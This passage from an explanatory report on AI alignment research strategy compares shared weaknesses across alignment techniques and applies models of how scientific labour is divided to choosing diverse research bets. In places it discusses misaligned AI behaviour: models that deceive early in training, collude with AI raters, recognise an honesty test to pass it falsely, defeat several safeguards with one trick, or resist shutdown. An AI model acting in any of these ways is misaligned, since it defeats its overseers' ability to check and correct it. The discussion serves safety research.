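The first three techniques have almost identical weaknesses. The only difference is that people do the rating in human feedback, so there is no second AI for the model to collude with. They are all cheap because they fit into the process companies already use, in which a model first learns from an enormous amount of text and developers then adjust its behaviour. But this also means that a model could learn to deceive before developers apply any of them. All three also depend on somebody being able to recognise a good answer.

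Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on using them together. As far as they know, nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

Bad generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI. It is close to what Soares calls the hard part, so the table partly supports his complaint. But Dung and Mai do not estimate how likely bad generalisation is, which is what Soares and Shah disagree about.

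### The safety tax as a shared weakness

Human feedback makes models more useful, so companies would pay for it even if they had no interest in preventing a catastrophe. But Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI systems to be much less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future, and a company that adopted them could fall behind. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to break down the tasks. A rule that nobody may build AI more powerful than the systems of 2010 is an extreme example of the safety tax. It would prevent AI catastrophes, but too many people would have reasons to break it.

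The two techniques that avoid most of the weaknesses of standard training could therefore both fail for the same economic reason. Even if they worked in a laboratory, they would do nothing for safety if no leading developer used them. Some long-shot projects in researchers' own fields have the same problem, including the gatekeeper that ARIA planned and then abandoned.

A technique with an unusual origin can still be cheap. AE Studio's empathy-inspired training was, but only because it starts from models companies have already trained. It resembles representation engineering, and early deception or bad generalisation could defeat it just as easily. An expert who wants to avoid these standard weaknesses will often have to propose something companies don't want to pay for.

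Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the expensive techniques, since they don't face the same competition, and that political action could make developers more willing to pay. This gives a reason to work on the shared condition directly, because a policy that got companies to accept a higher safety tax would improve the chances of Scientist AI, iterated amplification and a gatekeeper, whereas a technical advance on one of them would usually help only that one.

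### Counting weaknesses and measuring correlation

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they reached their verdicts by argument, without experiments. Some of the overlap comes from what they chose to compare. Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback, so it is no surprise that they fail together. The researchers also deliberately chose weaknesses that many techniques might share and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that falsehoods are easier to defend in a debate than truths. Adding a few specific weaknesses for each technique would make the table look much more varied, but the shared dangers would be just as serious.

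A bigger limitation is that the number of shared weaknesses is a poor guide to how often techniques would fail together. Suppose two techniques share five weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of mattering. The chance that any of the five defeats both is at most 5%. Another pair might share only bad generalisation, but if that has a 40% chance of happening and would defeat both, the second pair is far more likely to fail together. Debate and representation engineering could be such a pair. A "yes" also covers everything from a small chance of failure to near certainty, so two techniques with the same verdict may not be equally likely to fail.

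Some of the verdicts are also inconsistent. Dung and Mai's table lists iterated amplification as avoiding early deception and collusion, but in their discussion they write that it may be prone to both. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that escape deception. Iterated amplification has two weaknesses according to the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four according to the discussion. That undermines their statement that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest. They also conclude in the discussion that a capability jump could defeat Scientist AI, but mark this as unclear in the table.

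Dung and Mai discuss formal verification only in a footnote, where they point out that a mathematical guarantee could use too narrow a definition of safety, or apply to a system that performs too poorly for anyone to use. They don't assess Byrnes's work on social drives or the other brain-based approaches. They also exclude methods that limit the harm a misaligned system can do, such as monitoring, though they consider these methods promising because of how different they are. The table therefore covers mainstream alignment much better than the long shots that experts from other fields might choose.

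### Tests and objections since then

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also covers verification and guardrails that operate while a system is running. It concludes that these methods and alignment training each leave important failure modes open. It adds that even a very low failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. These points are a reason to combine methods, but they don't show whether the methods miss the same failures.

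*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest to measuring this directly, though it tested safeguards against misuse rather than alignment techniques. It found that seven safeguards did not fail independently, but it could not distinguish the overlap between any two safeguards' failures from the overlap between repeated attacks on an unprotected model. The safeguards may therefore fail together mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get through than others, rather than because particular safeguards work in similar ways. A similar test of alignment techniques would be harder to run, because researchers would need models misaligned and capable enough to defeat the techniques, and an independent way of knowing when the models had done so.

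A reader of *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, an article about Dung and Mai's paper, objected that correlations are the wrong thing to study, because an intelligent adversary, unlike a nuclear reactor, could look for ways to make safety systems fail at the same moment. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) had already acknowledged this possibility and partially answered it by saying that the AI would not know exactly which defences it faced. That answer is weaker if the AI has read the published research on them. Shared weaknesses still matter, since an adversary that can defeat ten safeguards with one trick has an easier job than one that needs ten tricks.

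### Safeguards used together and bets made in parallel

Dung and Mai mostly discuss safeguards stacked on one AI system, while the own-field argument is about research approaches that different people pursue at the same time. The same arithmetic applies to both, because everything is lost only if every attempt fails, but the usual probabilities are very different. If ten safeguards each work 90% of the time, perfect correlation makes total failure a billion times as likely as if they failed independently. If ten research bets each have a 10% chance of success, it raises the chance of total failure from 35% to 90%. That is a serious loss, but ten long shots were never expected to be highly reliable.

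Safeguards also have to work together. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are easy to combine because all four suit the standard process. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a different kind of system. The techniques that differ most are among the hardest to combine. This matters much less when choosing what to research, because developers could adopt whichever technique succeeded and drop the rest.

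Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready. Long-shot research can be worth funding as a source of such methods even if no company would use the result today and nobody could combine it with existing safeguards.

A research bet that visibly fails wastes time and money, but one that only seems to succeed could lead a company to release a dangerous system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that separate pieces of alignment research can share assumptions, methods and human biases, and that work done by AI agents may have even more in common. Someone who treats such results as independent could become far too confident that a system is safe, even if no single result is wrong. For example, if three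 teams develop different techniques but use the same honesty test, and a model has learned to recognise that test, all three will report success.

Researchers could reduce this risk by having teams test one another's techniques using their own methods. But somebody would still have to judge whether those methods were different enough, and Bowkis and colleagues say people are systematically unreliable at judging whether a body of research is broad enough.

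## When expert choices add up to a diversified portfolio

A research field's portfolio is all the approaches it pursues at one time, with the people and money behind each. When formal-methods experts, mathematicians and neuroscientists all bet on their own disciplines, the portfolio is diversified only if the bets depend on different conditions to succeed. It will look varied either way, because their tools are so different.

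### Five things that have to go right

Each of these bets depends on at least five conditions. Researchers must finish the work before companies build AI they can't control. The result must apply to the kind of AI that companies build, and developers must adopt it. A system that meets the result's standard must actually be safe. Finally, the expert must do useful work that AI wouldn't have done anyway, or choosing the bet adds little.

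The table rates how likely each condition is to hold for five projects, much as Dung and Mai rated mainstream techniques. These ratings are original to this report, and people who know the projects well could reasonably dispute them.

| Bet | Finished in time | Applies to the AI actually built | Developers adopt it | Right target | AI leaves the expert something to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods: a gatekeeper for powerful AI | Doubtful | Likely | Doubtful | Uncertain | Uncertain |
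| Formal methods: verified security software | Likely | Likely | Likely | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Mathematics: a theory of how networks learn | Doubtful | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Neuroscience: Byrnes's social drives | Uncertain | Doubtful | Doubtful | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Neuroscience: AE Studio's self-other overlap | Likely | Likely | Likely | Doubtful | Doubtful |

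Verified security software and AE Studio's training method are the easiest to finish and use, but their targets are the most doubtful. Secure software doesn't change what an AI is trying to do, and a model can be trained to tell a burglar the right room without becoming honest. The other three projects aim closer to the core of alignment, but are less likely to be ready in time or adopted by developers.

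The bets differ most in the kind of AI they depend on. A gatekeeper checks what an AI produces, so how the AI works inside matters little to its usefulness. A theory of how networks learn is useful if future systems learn roughly as today's do, while Byrnes's work is useful if future systems get their motives from a reward function, as he thinks people do. The mathematical or the neuroscientific bet could therefore be useful even if the other's assumption is wrong. Both may also be useful for the same AI, since a brain-like AI would probably contain a large learning network that mathematicians could study.

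The need for enough time is a more worrying condition because a shortage would hurt several bets at once. Resolution, Irving's non-profit, acknowledges that no theoretical alignment group has yet changed how companies train frontier models, and says the challenges of doing so within two or three years are immense. If powerful AI arrives that soon, the gatekeeper and the theory of learning will probably both be unfinished.

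The last column differs from the others because a bet can succeed even if AI takes over the expert's work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could speed up alignment research as they are already speeding up AI development. If they can, the field may need fewer experts. But if all three disciplines use the same few models, their bets could share those models' blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training AI systems to produce research that wins human approval leaves mistakes concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They contrast alignment with physics, where experiments eventually forced scientists to give up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. After a mistake about whether an AI is safe, there may be no chance to run another experiment.

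### Ten bets that need the same thing

Suppose a field has ten independent bets, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Now suppose that all ten need the same condition, which has a 20% chance of holding, and that each bet succeeds 25% of the time if it holds. Each bet's overall chance is still 5%, so experts who consider only their own prospects will notice no difference. But

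chance of at least one success = 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) = 18.9%.

More bets of this kind can never raise the total chance of success above 20%. An eleventh adds 0.28 percentage points, while an unrelated bet with a 2% chance of success adds 1.62 points, nearly six times as much.

The order in which people arrive also matters. With three of these bets under way, a fourth adds 2.1 points, while the unrelated bet would add 1.8. With four under way, a fifth adds 1.6 points, while the unrelated bet would add 1.7. So even if all the experts are equally skilled, working in one's own field can be good advice for the first few and bad advice for those who follow.

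A shared condition does much less harm if it will probably hold. If it has an 80% chance of holding, and each bet then succeeds 6.25% of the time, each of the ten bets still has a 5% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 38%. An eleventh such bet adds 2.6 percentage points, about twice as much as the unrelated 2% bet. Funders should therefore watch for conditions that are both shared and doubtful. Nobody can measure these chances for real alignment research, but a funder who thinks most of the current bets would fail if powerful AI came within three years can still identify proposals that would not.

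### What one more researcher adds

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) shows how sensible individual choices can leave a field's work badly divided. In his example, chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so all of them use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

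The chemists asked which method was better, when they should have asked which one would gain more from another chemist. In one version of Kitcher's model, if n people work on a method,

chance that it succeeds = p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the highest chance the method could ever reach and k is how quickly extra people help. Each newcomer adds less than the one before. If the two methods have ceilings p₁ and p₂ and the same k, and at most one of them can work, the best number of the N available people to put on the first method is

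n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, crystallography has a ceiling of 30%, model-building has a ceiling of 10%, and k is 0.05. If all 100 work on crystallography, the chance of success is 29.8%. One more crystallographer would add 0.01 percentage points, while the first model-builder would add 0.49. The best division is 61 crystallographers and 39 model-builders, which gives a 37.2% chance of success.

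Kitcher then imagines selfish chemists who only want to win a prize for finding the structure. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, a chemist can improve their odds by switching from a crowded method to a neglected one. On the same figures, they stop switching when 85 use crystallography and 15 build models, and the chance of success is 34.8%. Without anyone directing them, the selfish chemists do better than the high-minded ones, though this still isn't the best division.

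Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to a real reward system in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, however close the others came. Strevens explains the rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. Making the same discovery a second time adds little benefit for society, and the runner-up gets little credit for it. A scientist who wants credit therefore has a reason to consider how likely each programme is to succeed and how much their own work would help.

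Neither mechanism works as well in alignment. Kitcher assumes that everybody can recognise a correct answer, but alignment has no agreed test of success. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. A false success in alignment could be especially harmful, because researchers might abandon other approaches and whoever checked the result would get little credit.

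Alignment researchers also receive grants, jobs and citations long before anyone could award a prize for solving the problem, and these rewards tend to follow visible progress. *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post by two AI safety researchers, argued that almost nobody was working directly on the alignment of superintelligent AI. One commenter replied that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves, because today's problems come to resemble the long-run ones. That may be a good reason to do incremental work, but it also means that a long shot doesn't necessarily attract researchers just because it is neglected.

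The chemists in Kitcher's model are also interchangeable. He says a more realistic model would include differences in talent and interest, and that the difficulty of retraining may prevent scientists from spreading themselves well across fields. The own-field argument relies on both these differences and the difficulty of retraining. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models by Kitcher, Strevens and others, finds that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences among the scientists. That supports the idea that experts from other disciplines could help alignment, but it doesn't show that each expert should stay with an approach from their own discipline.

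Overconfidence in one's own field can even help the community. Kitcher points out that in the 1920s and 1930s geologists had apparently rigorous proof that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift, and Kitcher thinks it was better that somebody did. A neuroscientist who overrates neuroscience could keep a neglected approach to alignment alive in the same way. But this depends on people being stubborn about different things, because thirty mathematicians who all overrate the same theory don't provide thirty times the benefit of one.

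### When one discipline sends most of the people

If experts choose approaches from their own fields, each field's share of the portfolio depends on how many of its experts take part. Suppose 60 mathematicians, 25 formal-methods experts and five neuroscientists decide to work on alignment. Mathematics then gets two thirds of the effort, whether or not it offers the best bets. These numbers depend on how many people in each discipline are free to move and have heard the invitation to work on alignment.

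The latest detailed count of researchers by approach is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. According to its *Methodology* page, it covers the year to the end of November 2025, and the field is growing by around 20% a year. These are some of its estimates:

| Approach | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Improving models by training on their outputs | More than 500 |
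| Guaranteed safe AI, the wider area around ARIA's design | 10–100 |
| How networks develop during training, including singular learning theory | 10–50 |
| Proofs that a safety process would work with unlimited resources | 5–10 |
| How people and AI systems learn, including how people learn honesty | 4 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic work | 3 |
| Safety of brain-like AI, including Byrnes's work | 1–5 |

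The figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and a reader involved in AE Studio's work pointed out that the company's entry included invented titles. The same person can also appear under several approaches, so the rows can't be added up. But the differences between approaches are far too large for the method to explain. One more neuroscientist could noticeably enlarge the effort on brain-like AI, while another person training models would barely change the size of that effort.

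The count is also a year old. Since then, Tsimerman's institute has announced places for up to 30 mathematics faculty, and Resolution has said it wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. If all 30 visitors took up singular learning theory, they could double the effort in that field, or quadruple it if the lower estimate is right.

Suppose ten people work on a mathematical bet with a ceiling of 5% and a k of 0.1 in Kitcher's formula. Its chance of success is 3.2%. Another 30 people would raise that to 4.9%, a gain of 1.7 points. If those 30 instead split evenly among three unrelated, untried bets, each with the same k and a ceiling of only 3%, the chance that at least one of the four bets succeeds would be 8.6%, a gain of 5.4 points.

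Mathematicians can choose different bets. Resolution calls for work on complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and the estimation of very rare events, areas that suit people with different training. Logicians, geometers and probabilists could produce a more varied set of bets than people from several disciplines who all work on debate.

If mathematicians move into alignment research because AI now proves so many theorems, their arrival is weak evidence that mathematical approaches to alignment have become more promising. They may also arrive just as AI takes over their part of the work.

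A small bet can also have too few people. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of workers, and extra people stop helping once it has enough. If a bet reaches its full 5% chance of success with ten people, a lone researcher has a 0.14% chance and a group of five has a 2.5% chance. Ten people working separately on ten such bets would have about a 1.4% chance of at least one success, while two groups of five on separate bets would have a 4.9% chance. Some of the approaches with three or four people may be below critical mass.

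A large, crowded field might then stay crowded, because no researcher gains by being the only one to leave. Kitcher proposes letting the head of a laboratory move the whole group at once. A cohort of visiting mathematicians could do something similar if its members agreed to work on a few neglected problems instead of all joining the best-known one.

### When own-field choices diversify the field

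Experts who bet on their own fields are most likely to diversify a portfolio when the mainstream is large, enough people join from each of several disciplines to form working groups, and the bets depend on different uncertain assumptions. Newcomers also need to know what others are already working on. Alignment meets some of these requirements. For example, the work of the few neuroscientists preparing for brain-like AI doesn't depend much on whether a theory of today's networks succeeds.

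Researchers who choose work in their own fields add much less variety when most newcomers come from one discipline or learned the same account of the problem, as Refine's applicants largely had. Their choices also diversify the portfolio less when everyone depends on the same AI models, or when the main danger is running out of time. For example, if a mathematician and a formal-methods expert each need ten years, pursuing both approaches does not hedge against powerful AI arriving in three.

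Better information helps only if people don't all react to it in the same way. If 30 newcomers read that an approach has three researchers and all join it, the approach goes from neglected to overcrowded. To avoid this, they would need to announce their plans as they made them, so that those deciding later could choose something else.

### Publishing what each bet assumes

Researchers could publish the conditions under which their approach would fail and estimate how likely each one is. A funder could then check whether several proposals are at risk from the same condition.

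Arb Research has made a start by listing how each approach is meant to help, along with published criticism. Its entry on guaranteed safe AI notes that the approach doesn't require a way to get AI systems to reveal what they know, but it does require a solution to the problem of ontology, which roughly means finding the right terms in which to describe the world. Knowing what an approach requires is much more useful for comparing bets than knowing the name of its discipline.

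The review also sorts approaches by the problem they might help with. It lists 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and only six under the tendency of an AI with a goal to resist correction. These counts could point a funder to a neglected problem, but they don't measure diversification. Approaches to different problems can share a weakness, and the 24 approaches to specifying values might be quite diverse if some need brain data, some need new mathematics and others need a law.

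A first pass at this remedy would take around 140 hours, or less than a month of one person's work, at two hours for each of about 70 approaches. A careful version would take longer, and the researchers would need to correct mistakes. Candour also puts them at a disadvantage, because a proposal that lists five ways to fail can look worse than one that lists none. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same list from every applicant. But researchers who learn that their approaches share a weakness may still have good personal reasons to keep working on them.

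### Funding bets that avoid the common condition

In the ten-bet example, a funder who supports the unrelated 2% bet instead of an eleventh 5% bet adds 1.34 more percentage points to the field's chance of success. But the 2% bet looks less than half as promising by itself and will probably fail, so funders who judge each grant by its own results will find the choice hard to defend.

They could also work on the condition itself, as Dung and Mai suggest doing for the safety tax. Raising its probability from 20% to 21% would add 0.94 points, while an unlimited number of further bets that depend on it would add only 1.13 points in total.

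Pursuing a variety of approaches on a large scale is expensive. Resolution's base grant was $108 million, which came six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, but experienced researchers are harder to find than money. Resolution accepts that its hiring may worsen the shortage for other groups, and it doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. If it hires the only two people pursuing a neglected approach elsewhere and gives them different work, the field could end up with more money but less variety. Funders can limit this damage by paying for training and continuing to support small groups, though newly trained researchers may take years to become useful.

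### Moving some people off their best-fit bet

The most direct remedy is to ask some experts to work on an approach that suits them less well. When ten bets already depend on the same 20% condition, an unrelated bet adds more than an eleventh bet of the same kind if its chance of success is above 0.35%. An expert with a 5% chance of success in their own field would therefore help more by moving to an unrelated approach, even if they were 14 times less likely to succeed there.

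The usual loss from changing field seems smaller than that. In Hill and colleagues' study, the share of hits was about 70% lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest. If moving to an unrelated bet cut an expert's chance of success by the same proportion, from 5% to 1.5%, the move would still add 1.2 percentage points to the portfolio's chance of success. The study defines hits by citations, which are a poor proxy for success in alignment, and the unrelated bet might be much less promising to begin with. But the penalty for switching is not by itself a good reason for an eleventh person to stay.

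If the existing bets don't share a doubtful condition, the same move would waste expertise. With ten independent bets that each have a 5% chance of success, an eleventh raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 3.0 percentage points, while moving to a 1.5% bet raises it by 0.9. Sending a neuroscientist to work on proofs would also be a mistake if brain-based work has only a few people and mathematics has plenty.

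The people who move bear most of the burden. They lose time to retraining, publish less at first and accept a lower chance of personal success to improve the field's chances. A funder could pay for a year of retraining and agree in advance not to judge that year by publications. It could also move several people together, so that they have colleagues and the new research direction has enough researchers to sustain it.

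Comparative advantage is most useful for deciding who should move to a different research bet. Once a funder has decided that an unrelated bet needs somebody, the best candidate could be a mathematician whose current theory already has 40 people working on it and whose departure would barely slow that work, even if someone else would be better at the new work.
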